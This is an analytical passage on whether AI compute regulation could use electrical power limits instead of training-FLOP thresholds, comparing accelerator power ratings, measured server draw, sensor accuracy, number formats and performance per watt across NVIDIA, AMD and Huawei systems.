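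NVIDIA's Blackwell generation has an even wider range of names and power limits. NVIDIA gives 1,000 W for the B200, Lee and colleagues give 1,200 W for the GB200, and Wccftech gives up to 1,400 W for the later Blackwell Ultra. If a regulator recorded only that a company owned 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, their combined rating could be anywhere from 10 to 14 MW.

Customers can change the power limit after they install the chips. NVIDIA has two standard settings: MaxP, the highest power setting, and MaxQ, a lower cap that gives the most performance per watt. NVIDIA's *Workload Power Profile Solution (WPPS) Introduction* describes software that lets an administrator choose between them before each job. A cluster could therefore run at MaxQ during an inspection and switch to MaxP afterward.

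Whole racks also have these two settings. NVIDIA uses a TDP of 227 kW at MaxP for its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs. Hashrate Index, an industry blog, puts the same rack at about 190 kW at MaxQ and 230 kW at MaxP. A 10 MW limit would allow 44 racks at 227 kW or 52 at 190 kW, a difference of 576 GPUs.

NVIDIA's MaxLPS system moves unused power between racks while they run. Racks rarely all need their maximum power at the same time, so an operator can install racks whose combined maximum ratings exceed the power the site can deliver. NVIDIA claims that MaxLPS, together with cooling water at up to 45 °C, which takes less energy to cool, can fit up to 40 per cent more GPUs within the same site power. It tells builders to size the wiring and cooling at each rack for MaxP, but the building's water loop for MaxQ.

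A rule based on chip ratings would work best if it used the highest sustained power limit that the firmware accepts for a specific model, form factor and cooling version. Customers can't exceed that limit with ordinary settings, and it doesn't change from job to job. However, it overstates the power draw of a company that always runs its chips at the lower-power MaxQ setting. Using each company's chosen setting would be fairer but would require continuous checks.

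The maker can revise even the highest limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* describes an increase in the Rubin GPU's rating from 1.8 kW to 2.3 kW before launch. The two figures may simply be two settings of one chip, since an extra 500 W for each of 72 GPUs comes to 36 kW, almost exactly the gap between the rack's MaxQ and MaxP figures. A law would need to specify both the setting and the date of the rating.

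### Chips with no public rating

NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for Vera Rubin has ten rows for the GPU's speed in different kinds of arithmetic but no row for its power. A power figure of 1,800 W appears only in footnotes to performance charts, as an assumption behind NVIDIA's projections. NVIDIA's specification table for the GB300 NVL72 rack has no power row either.

AMD's page for the MI400 series describes the MI455X's memory and speed in detail but omits its power consumption. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) reports that AMD hasn't disclosed the figure and estimates it at more than 2 kW, because a rack with 72 of the chips consumes upwards of 245 kW, most of it used by the GPUs.

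ServeTheHome suggests that AMD would prefer to sell the MI455X by the rack. If so, a rating for a single chip is of little use to customers, who need to power and cool the whole rack. NVIDIA keeps the detailed thermal and electrical specifications for its Vera Rubin rack on a partner site that requires an account. A regulator could probably obtain such documents on request, but a member of the public trying to add up a company's chips could not.

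The figures for Google's and Amazon's chips are less well supported. Gao and colleagues describe their whole list as "from vendor specifications", and their entries for the H100, H200 and B200 match NVIDIA's own numbers. But they cite no Google or Amazon document that would let a reader check the figures of 230 W, 350 W and 300 W.

The paper's energy figures may also be unreliable in general. Its text gives 0.1 to 1 watt-hour (360 to 3,600 joules) per output token on an H100, but its results for one widely used model range from 0.18 to 0.62 joules per token across 19 services. Differences in hardware can't plausibly explain a gap of several hundred times, so one of the two ranges is probably wrong.

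Gao and colleagues multiply TDP by an assumed utilisation of 70 per cent where providers disclose nothing better, so a 20 per cent error in a chip's TDP produces an equal error in its estimated energy use. That may be tolerable in a ranking of AI services, but in a law it could put a company with 9 MW of chips on the wrong side of a 10 MW limit.

A legislature could close these gaps by requiring makers to file a maximum power limit for every accelerator they sell or use. NVIDIA and AMD would mostly be rating hardware that belongs to other companies, and those customers need the figure to be accurate. Google and Amazon run large numbers of their own chips in their own data centres, so each would be rating the hardware that determines whether the law applies to it.

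## How rated power compares with measured power

AI servers usually draw less than their rated power. In two sets of measurements on servers with eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators, the highest reading was 8.76 kW against a rating of 10.2 kW, and the heaviest training run averaged less than 8 kW. A single accelerator can still exceed its rating by 50 per cent or more for a few milliseconds, because the rating limits only its average power over about a second.

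### One H100 server on a meter

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of an H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They took readings at the rack's power distribution unit, which supplies electricity to the servers, so the readings cover the processors, memory and fans as well as the accelerators.

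The researchers trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, with two batch sizes (the number of images the model processes in each training step). They also fine-tuned a model that answers questions about pictures, built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. To find the server's maximum power draw, they ran GPU Burn, a program that performs matrix multiplications continuously, first alone and then alongside a stress test for the CPUs.

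| Workload | Median power | Highest reading | Median as share of 10.2 kW | GPU load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | Not given | 18% | Not given |
| ResNet, 512 images per step | 4.68 kW | 5.02 kW | 46% | 36% |
| ResNet, 4,096 images per step | 6.26 kW | 6.48 kW | 61% | 77% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 7.92 kW | 8.42 kW | 78% | 93% |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 kW | Not given | 78% | 100% |
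| GPU and processor stress test | 8.43 kW | 8.48 kW | 83% | 100% |

GPU load here is the monitoring software's measure of how busy the accelerators were, not the share of peak FLOP/s they achieved.

The highest reading, 8.48 kW, came from the combined stress test and was 17 per cent below the rating. Training the language model drew only about 0.5 kW less than the stress test, so an easy workload can't explain the low readings.

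Most of the gap between rated and measured power seems to come from server components other than the accelerators. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kW at their limit of 700 W each. If they were at that limit during the combined stress test, the rest of the server drew about 2.9 kW, compared with its 4.6 kW share of the rating.

Builders design for the rating because supplying too little power is a worse mistake than supplying too much. Brookhaven provides 70 kW for a rack of five of these servers, whose ratings add up to 51 kW. Six servers at the highest measured draw would also need about 51 kW, and Latif and colleagues conclude that the rack could take a sixth server without losing its planned safety margin.

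The two ResNet runs also show why power draw is a poor guide to a job's energy use. The run with the smaller batches drew less power but took more than 26 hours instead of 5, and used 123 kWh instead of 30 kWh for the same number of passes through the data.

This was one server with one cooling system, and large models train on thousands of servers at once.

### A model fitted to nine training runs

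Newkirk and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the Brookhaven study, added measurements from larger groups of servers. These came from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company that had submitted power data with its results for MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Each server also had eight H100s and a 10.2 kW rating, but the servers used different processors and worked in groups of up to 64.

The company recorded power about every two seconds. Newkirk and colleagues give the interval for the Brookhaven readings as five minutes, though the original study gives one minute. The combined dataset has 116,646 readings from nine training runs.

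The Brookhaven language model had the highest average of any run, at 7.79 kW, or 76 per cent of the rating. A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, averaged 7.67 kW per server across 64 servers. The highest single reading was 8.76 kW, or 86 per cent of the rating, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Averages are lower than the highest readings partly because power drops whenever accelerators wait for results from other parts of the system.

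Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a server's average power from the amount of arithmetic it does:

average power = 1.86 kW + β × log(x) / (5.11 + log(x))

Here x is the number of floating-point operations each server performs in one training step, and 1.86 kW is the idle draw. The fitted β is 6.89 kW for language models and 6.28 kW for image networks. As x grows, the fraction approaches 1, so predicted power for a language model levels off at 8.75 kW, well below the rating. Newkirk and colleagues gave each training run equal weight so that the longest runs and largest groups would not dominate the result.

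They compared three ways of estimating the energy a run had used, each based on its duration:

- Multiplying by the server's 10.2 kW rating gave an average error of 37 per cent.
- Multiplying by the combined 5.6 kW rating of the eight accelerators gave an average error of 27 per cent.
- Multiplying by the power that the formula predicted gave an average error of about 11 per cent.

For the heaviest run, the server rating is 31 per cent too high and the combined accelerator rating is 28 per cent too low. The formula's error fell to 5.4 per cent on four runs held back for testing, probably because those runs kept the hardware busier.

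The formula still misses some factors that affect power. Two runs of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the same number of operations per server in each step, but the run on 8 servers averaged 7.73 kW per server and the run on 64 averaged 5.91 kW. The 64-server run lasted only about two minutes, so starting up and finishing probably took a bigger share of its time.

A more detailed model can predict a single chip's power more accurately. Lee and colleagues estimate how busy each part of a GPU will be and use this to predict the H100's power with an average error of 7 per cent. Run time alone would be a poor guide to power, since two multiplications that took a similar time drew 54 W and 150 W.

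Neither method would be easy for a regulator to use. Newkirk and colleagues calculated x from the batch size, the number of layers and other details of each training run, which a regulator would have to get from the developer.

### Newer chips

Measurements on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips show that an accelerator can draw almost its rated power or far less, depending on the program. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested the B200, rated at 1,000 W, and the B300, rated at 1,100 W in their servers. They read the built-in power sensor on one of eight accelerators 20 times a second and assumed the other seven drew similar power. The table gives average power as a share of the rating, with each program set up for its highest speed.

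| Task | Model | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | ViT-Large | 97% | 95% |
| Classifying images | ResNet-50 | 80% | 53% |
| Classifying images | EfficientNet-B4 | 65% | 57% |
| Classifying images | ConvNeXt-Base | 76% | 36% |
| Training | ViT-Large | 93% | 92% |
| Training | ResNet-50 | 58% | 46% |

ViT-Large is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. It spends most of its time on a few large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip busy. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base use many small operations, and the B300 seems to sit idle between them. Zand and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA hadn't yet tuned its software for the new chip, though they couldn't rule out delays in launching each operation. If untuned software is the cause, an update could raise the chip's power draw on the same task.

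When a model is serving users, power draw also depends on how requests arrive. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power readings, a steady stream of requests kept a GPU near its power limit. When requests arrived in bursts, the same GPU running the same model switched between idling and working, and the spread of the middle 90 per cent of readings widened from about 20 W to 1,100 W.

Some operators deliberately run their accelerators below the rated power. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators. The GB200 is rated at 1,200 W, but Meta planned for a limit of 960 W. In Meta's simulations, cutting the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W reduced each accelerator's performance by only 5 per cent. The power saved would let Meta install more accelerators.

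Meta allotted 49.2 kW to each rack of 36 accelerators. It would have allotted 72.1 kW if it had not allowed for the fact that some parts rarely reach their maximum power together. After installation, Meta ran a test model and found that it could raise each accelerator's power limit to 1,020 W while keeping the rack's typical draw close to 49.2 kW.

According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Meta similarly runs the B200 at 750 W instead of 1,000 W so that air can cool it. Multiplying the number of Meta's B200s by the maker's rating would overstate their maximum sustained draw by a third, before taking the workload into account.

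### Peaks above the rating

In *PACER*, Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026) from AMD and the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied short power peaks on AMD's MI300X, an accelerator rated at 750 W. They recorded its power every millisecond with the chip's built-in counters.

The peaks happen because a chip running AI can switch programs faster than its firmware can react. A language model runs as a long series of small programs, many lasting less than a millisecond, while the firmware adjusts the clock speed only every one or two milliseconds. If a demanding program follows a light one, it starts at the clock speed chosen for the light one, and power rises above the limit until the firmware slows the chip down.

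For the AI programs in the study, about 80 per cent of the peaks were between 1.0 and 1.2 times the rating. The highest reached 1.7 times the rating, or about 1,275 W, but such peaks occurred less than 1 per cent of the time. Most came while a model was reading a user's prompt, which takes more intensive computation than writing the answer. Power averaged over 50 milliseconds looked steady.

The counters average power over a millisecond, so they understate the height of shorter peaks. Jain and colleagues also cite other researchers who measured peaks up to 500 W above the rating on other accelerators.

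These peaks above the rating improve performance. When Jain and colleagues held the MI300X strictly to 750 W, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 26 per cent longer to begin its answer. Allowing peaks of up to 1.3 times the rating restored nearly all of the lost speed. A law that prohibited even brief draws above the rating would therefore slow some AI programs considerably, with little effect on electricity use.

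Hardware makers plan for peaks like these. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that writes shared hardware standards, has a specification for accelerator modules that sets how long each level of power may last. Jain and colleagues give these limits for a module rated at 700 W:

| Multiple of the rating | Power | Longest permitted duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1,400 W | 20 microseconds |
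| 1.7 | 1,190 W | 2 milliseconds |
| 1.5 | 1,050 W | 5 milliseconds |
| 1.25 | 875 W | 10 milliseconds |
| 1.1 | 770 W | 20 milliseconds |
| 1.0 | 700 W | No limit |

The specification allows a module to draw up to 1.5 times its TDP for up to 5 milliseconds, but its average power over any full second must stay within its rating. Most of the peaks measured on the MI300X were much lower than 1.5 times TDP. It is therefore misleading to say that accelerators generally peak at that level.

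Peaks this short have little effect on the average. If a 700 W module draws 1,050 W for 5 milliseconds and 700 W for the rest of a second, its average is 701.75 W. Drawing slightly less than 700 W for the rest of that second would bring the average down to 700 W. A server meter that records a value every two seconds, or every few minutes, is too slow to track these peaks. Accelerators in the same building also don't all peak in the same millisecond, so their combined power is smoother than that of any one chip.

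The permitted peak can depend on the server as well as the chip. Meta's servers can supply a 1,000 W module with an average of 1,360 W over 50 milliseconds, which is more than the specification requires. Zhang and colleagues used this allowance to speed up the training of Meta's recommendation models on AMD's MI350X by 3 to 6 per cent.

Measured power also depends on where the meter is. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), NVIDIA reports that energy storage in its GB300 racks cuts the peak power they take from the grid by about 30 per cent. The accelerators' own power draw doesn't change. A law that limited power would need to specify where to measure it and over what period to average it. Averaging over at least one second would avoid penalizing millisecond peaks.

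### How accurate built-in sensors are

The cheapest way to compare an accelerator's power draw with its rating is to read its built-in sensor. The owner needs no extra equipment and can collect readings from thousands of chips with standard software such as NVIDIA's nvidia-smi.

Yang (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, compared nvidia-smi readings with an external meter and found that the sensors on the A100 and H100 measure power during only 25 per cent of the running time. Suppose a chip draws 700 W for a quarter of each cycle and 300 W for the rest, for an average of 400 W. The sensor would report 700 W if it always measured during the high-power quarter and 300 W if it always measured during the low-power part.

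These errors should largely cancel out over a long run unless the program's cycle matches the sensor's. Yang reduced the error in energy measurements by 35 per cent on average, and by up to 65 per cent, by correcting for the sensor's behaviour. The study came out before the Blackwell chips, so its figures may not apply to the B200 and B300.

Built-in sensors also respond slowly. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source power meter, explains that manufacturers' software has typically returned only averaged values. NVIDIA added instantaneous readings in a driver update in May 2023, but the sampling rate remained low. Some researchers repeat a short program for thousands of times its normal duration or more to collect enough readings.

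An external meter avoids these problems but measures the whole server. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) compared the GPU sensor's readings with those of a calibrated laboratory meter connected to the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. The meter's error was at most 0.07 per cent of the reading plus 0.04 per cent of its measuring range. But the difference between the two readings includes the power used by the processors, memory and fans, so it isn't a direct measure of the GPU sensor's error.

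Meta found that a different built-in sensor, the one in its racks' power supplies, consistently overstated power. Ardestani and colleagues compared it with an oscilloscope on a rack's incoming supply and with meters on the panels that feed several racks. The bias probably exists because the power supplies' makers would rather overstate power than risk an overload. Meta now uses the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which closely matches the panel meters.

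An accelerator's own sensor is also an unreliable check on its rating if the firmware uses that sensor to enforce the power limit, because an error would affect both the reading and the limit. A sensor that read 5 per cent too low would let a 700 W chip draw about 737 W while the owner's software showed 700 W, and only an external meter could reveal the difference.

### Estimating power from ratings, and chips from power

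A rating works best as an approximate upper limit on sustained power and is a poor estimate of what the hardware actually draws. For example, 980 H100 servers have a combined rating of about 10 MW. Based on the measurements above, they would draw about 1.8 MW when idle, 7.6 MW during heavy language-model training and 8.3 MW in the most demanding stress test. A rule that counted ratings would treat the owner as a 10 MW operator in all three cases, which may be the intended result if the law's purpose is to limit capacity.

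The error reverses when someone uses measured power to estimate how many chips a company has. If the servers at a site draw 10 MW during heavy training, dividing by the 10.2 kW rating gives 980 servers, while dividing by the measured average of 7.79 kW gives about 1,280. At eight accelerators per server, using the rating would undercount them by roughly 2,400.

Lower power limits have the same effect. Meta calculated that its 150 MW site could hold 74,000 GB200s at their full 1,200 W rating or 86,000 at 960 W, and it installed about 83,000. A regulator who estimated the number of accelerators from the site's capacity and NVIDIA's rating would have missed about 9,000.

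## Why the same number of watts can mean very different amounts of computation

A regulator who knows a site's power use, and even its number of accelerators, still doesn't know how much computation the site performs. In 16-bit arithmetic, 20 MW of NVIDIA's GB200 racks can perform more than twice as many operations per second as 20 MW of Huawei's CloudMatrix system. On NVIDIA's newest racks, switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raises the peak speed almost ninefold without changing the power rating.

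### Converting energy into operations

A training run's computation and its energy use both depend on the number of chips and the running time:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

energy (joules) = chips × seconds × watts per chip

Dividing the first by the second removes the number of chips and the running time:

FLOP per joule = (peak FLOP/s per chip / watts per chip) × utilisation

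The part in brackets is the chip's performance per watt. A TDP gives only the watts. The datasheet lists peak speed separately, and utilisation depends on the developer's software and network.

As an example, take a run on H100s that just reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as 989 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, each chip performs about 396 trillion operations per second, so the run takes about 7.0 million GPU-hours. Its energy use in gigawatt-hours (GWh), before any building overhead, depends on which power figure goes into the second equation:

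| Power figure | Watts per chip | Energy for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rating | 700 | 4.9 GWh |
| Node rating | 1,275 | 9.0 GWh |
| 76% of node rating, the heaviest measured training average | 969 | 6.8 GWh |

The assumed utilisation matters even more than the choice of power figure. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. At 969 W per chip, the run would use 13.6 GWh at 20 per cent utilisation and 4.5 GWh at 60 per cent. The actual gap would be somewhat narrower, since a chip that waits more usually draws less power.

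Suppose a developer's electricity records show that a training run on H100s used 6.8 GWh. Depending on utilisation, the run could have performed anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator couldn't tell from these records whether the model had crossed the EU threshold.

### What 20 MW of computing equipment can do

The amount of computation a power limit allows also depends on the chip. The table applies the 20 MW figure from one proposed bill to three systems. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and all speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic.

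| System | Accelerators | Power | Peak speed | Peak speed of 20 MW | Days to 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 node | 8 | 10.2 kW | 7.9 petaFLOP/s | 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 187 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 145 kW | 180 petaFLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 117 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 559 kW | 300 petaFLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 270 |

The H100 figures and the GB200 rack's speed come from NVIDIA. NVIDIA lists the rack at 360 petaFLOP/s, which assumes a shortcut called sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is 180 petaFLOP/s. NVIDIA's specification table has no power figure for the rack, so the 145 kW comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*.

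SpaceX reported in a company filing that about 110,000 GB200 processors use about 210 MW, according to *Colossus 2*, a profile of a Memphis data centre by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That is roughly 137 kW for every 72 processors, slightly less than the 145 kW figure. Using 137 kW would raise the GB200's total for 20 MW to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which doesn't change the comparison much.

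The figures for Huawei's system are less certain. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts its speed at 300 petaFLOP/s, and Tom's Hardware gives its power as 559 kW. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* also puts the speed at just over 300 petaFLOP/s but describes "substantial gaps" in the information about Huawei's chips. The speed and power figures are best treated as analysts' estimates.

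Estimates of the difference vary slightly. Patel and colleagues calculate that CloudMatrix uses 4.1 times as much power as the NVIDIA rack and 2.5 times as much per operation. The figures from Tom's Hardware give 3.9 times and 2.3 times. Patel and colleagues may have assumed about 136 kW for the NVIDIA rack, which would explain the discrepancy and match SpaceX's filing.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Huawei. CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, four of which hold only the switches that connect its 384 chips. The NVIDIA figures cover a single rack or server, so they leave out the extra power a large cluster would need for the network between racks or servers.

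Estimates for real data centres show a similar difference. Epoch AI expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's peak speed. It estimates that Colossus 2 has 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of computing equipment, or about 1,175 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 on 170 MW, or about 476 per megawatt. This comparison is only partial confirmation, because Epoch AI estimated the Horinger site's capacity using the chips' known efficiency.

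A limit in watts would therefore restrict companies with less efficient chips the most. US export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying NVIDIA's best accelerators, so a 20 MW limit would leave them with less than half the computation of an American competitor under the same limit.

### Number formats

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. With fewer bits, the arithmetic circuits can be smaller and the chip moves less data, so it can perform more operations for the same power. However, using fewer bits also increases rounding error, which can make training unstable. In 2025, Erben and colleagues described 16-bit numbers as the industry standard, at least in published work, and 8-bit numbers as promising. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now states that, to the best of the group's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers.

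The next table repeats the 20 MW calculation for different formats. It includes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at its maximum rating of 227 kW, with speeds from NVIDIA.

| Peak speed of 20 MW | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 nodes | 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s | Not offered |
| GB200 NVL72 racks | 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 5.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 racks | 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s |

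The highest figure is 14 times the lowest. Nearly all of Vera Rubin's advantage over the GB200 is in lower-precision formats; in 16-bit arithmetic, it performs hardly any more operations per watt. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A 20 MW Vera Rubin site would reach only a quarter of that threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, but more than twice the threshold in 4-bit.

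Whether a law should count operations of different precision equally is debatable. In their measurement guidance, Erben and colleagues recommend doing so. They argue that for two models trained with the same total FLOP, the number format makes only a marginal difference to capability. Under this rule, moving the 10^25 FLOP run on H100s from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic leaves its training compute unchanged. If utilisation and power per chip stay the same, the run takes half as many GPU-hours, and its energy use drops from 6.8 to 3.4 GWh. A FLOP threshold would treat the two runs alike, but an energy threshold set just low enough to cover the 16-bit run would not cover the 8-bit one.

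Elsewhere in the study, Erben and colleagues depart from this rule for BitNet, a design that stores each of a model's parameters in about one bit. They suggest counting about 0.16 operations per parameter and token instead of the usual 6, because a BitNet multiplication and addition together take 0.20 picojoules instead of 7.66. That adjustment in effect measures energy, and it would let a BitNet developer train with 38 times as many operations before reaching the same threshold. A regulator would have to choose between the two approaches.

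NVIDIA's published speeds also depend on whether they assume sparsity. With sparsity, half of the model's numbers in each small block are zero, and the chip skips them. Manufacturers count the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the stated speed. Epoch AI halves such figures because, as far as it knows, frontier training generally doesn't use sparsity.

NVIDIA has changed how it reports peak performance between generations. For 16-bit arithmetic, it lists 360 petaFLOP/s with sparsity for the GB200 rack and 288 petaFLOP/s without sparsity for the Vera Rubin rack. The newer rack therefore appears 20 per cent slower, but it is 60 per cent faster when both are measured without sparsity. The same error would arise under a law that referred to "peak performance as published by the manufacturer".

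Even H100-equivalents depend on the number format used to calculate them. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds, while Parshall, following a draft treaty, uses 16-bit speeds. One Rubin GPU counts as about 4 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and nearly 9 in 8-bit.

### How performance per watt changes over time

The next table divides each NVIDIA chip's peak speed by its power rating. Rubin appears at both of its reported ratings.

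| Chip | Power figure | 16-bit speed per watt | 8-bit speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.4 trillion FLOP/s | 2.8 trillion FLOP/s |
| GB200 (each GPU) | 1,200 W | 2.1 trillion FLOP/s | 4.2 trillion FLOP/s |
| Rubin | 1,800 W | 2.2 trillion FLOP/s | 9.7 trillion FLOP/s |
| Rubin | 2,300 W | 1.7 trillion FLOP/s | 7.6 trillion FLOP/s |

These chip-level figures are higher than a working system can achieve. The H100's 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt falls to 0.78 trillion when the calculation uses the node rating.

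Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that 16-bit performance per watt had historically doubled every two years across leading chips. Chips available at the same time can also differ. Meta's MTIA accelerator reached 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100, a gap of more than a year of average progress.

If efficiency keeps improving by 40 per cent a year, a fixed limit in watts will allow 5.4 times as much computation after five years. To hold the permitted computation steady, a regulator would have to lower a 20 MW limit to 14.3 MW after one year and to 3.7 MW after five. Owners who had kept their old chips would then break the limit without gaining any computing capacity. The regulator could exempt older equipment, but it would need to know which chips each site contained.

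Operators also replace and add chips at existing sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. The site's power would grow by two thirds, while its computing capacity would grow to about four and a half times its current level.

### Estimating training compute without power ratings

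Developers and regulators can already estimate training compute without a power rating. Erben and colleagues describe two methods. The hardware-based method uses the number of chips, their speed and utilisation, and the training time. The parameter-based method uses the number of parameters and training tokens. It counts only active parameters because some models use only part of their network for each token.

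The second method is simple but fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts. The two methods can disagree by up to a factor of two, especially if some of the inputs are guesses.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation. It works for any training technique, and the developer doesn't have to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. But it can't show which operations went into which technique, so it is better suited to a law that counts all operations than to one with exemptions.

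They also recommend that developers make both estimates and take the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower number. If one method gave 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the other 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean would be 0.93 × 10^25, just under the EU threshold, while the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10^25, just over it.

Erben and colleagues see a use for energy data as a cross-check. The EU AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which a regulator could use to estimate how long the chips ran. In the H100 example, dividing 6.8 GWh by the chip rating gives 9.7 million GPU-hours, and dividing by the node rating gives 5.3 million. The correct figure is 7.0 million. Estimates based on power ratings are too inaccurate to settle a close case, but they can expose a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten between estimates, which Erben and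 colleagues suggest treating as evidence of non-compliance.

### Watts as a substitute for training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend training compute on much the same grounds as Erben and colleagues: risk, early estimates, outside verification and cost. They add that training compute is easy to measure and hard to circumvent.

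Circumvention is the biggest weakness of a threshold set in watts. With a given model design and algorithm, a developer that reduces its training compute gets a less capable model, so it has little to gain from staying under a compute threshold. But it can reduce its power use without losing capability by buying newer chips, using 8-bit arithmetic, or running fewer chips for longer. Heim and Koessler don't regard better algorithms as circumvention, because algorithmic improvements reflect gradual progress in the field. The same could be said of more efficient chips, but a developer can change its number format or extend its training schedule as soon as it learns of a limit.

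Watts are also a less direct indicator of risk than training compute. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations from training compute to a model's prediction error, then to its capabilities, and finally to risk. Using watts adds another link, between watts and compute. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome requirements, which implies that a threshold in watts should impose lighter requirements than one in FLOP.

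Power works about as well as training compute, or better, for measurement, early warning and outside verification, at least for a site as a whole. It may also be better on cost. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a compute threshold protects small developers less over time. The number of operations a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every two years, so a fixed FLOP threshold gradually reaches smaller companies.

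The cost of AI chips per watt, by contrast, has stayed almost flat, according to Epoch AI, which estimates the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that price, 20 MW costs about $760 million and would probably cost a similar amount with the next generation of chips. A threshold in watts would therefore keep applying to companies with roughly the same level of investment. That is an advantage if lawmakers mainly want to regulate the biggest spenders, but it doesn't keep the threshold in line with what models can do.

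### Power as an upper bound

A supporter of power limits could reply that FLOP counts have many of the same weaknesses. The counts depend on the number format and on whether the peak speed assumes sparsity. Estimating FLOP from hardware requires the developer's utilisation figure, and estimating it from parameters and tokens requires the developer's figures for both. Switching methods therefore doesn't help a regulator who distrusts the developer's records.

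Power also limits what a site can compute, even though it doesn't determine what the site actually computes. A regulator can calculate the maximum without any records from the developer:

maximum FLOP = watts × seconds × best available performance per watt × highest plausible utilisation

At 227 kW, a Vera Rubin rack performs up to 5.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. If 60 per cent is the highest plausible utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes at least 8.3 GWh, and a site with 950 kW of computing equipment would need a year to complete it. Erben and colleagues consider training runs of more than a year unlikely. A site well below 950 kW could therefore be ruled out for 8-bit training of this size, whatever chips it held. If developers could train entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, the cut-off would fall to about 475 kW.

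But such a limit would catch many sites that fall far short of 10^26 FLOP. The same 950 kW would produce only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year with CloudMatrix systems, 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation. Most sites also run below full capacity. Epoch AI puts the average power use of the 99 AI data centres it tracks at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

The regulator would also have to be careful in choosing the best performance per watt, because a figure based on the maximum power rating can be too low. For a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA gives a total 8-bit speed of 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 7.0 trillion FLOP/s per watt. That is 26 per cent more than the figure based on the rack's 227 kW rating. The site fits in more GPUs by sharing power between them, and NVIDIA counts every GPU at its full datasheet speed. The GPUs may not reach that speed on less power, but a cautious regulator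 would still use the higher figure.

The calculation applies to one site at a time, and a developer can use several. Parshall describes training methods in which separate groups of chips each train their own copy of a model and exchange updates only occasionally. In Parshall's simulations, splitting a run this way added little to the total computation unless there were many groups with limited memory and slow connections. A limit on each site would need a rule for combining the sites a developer uses for one run.

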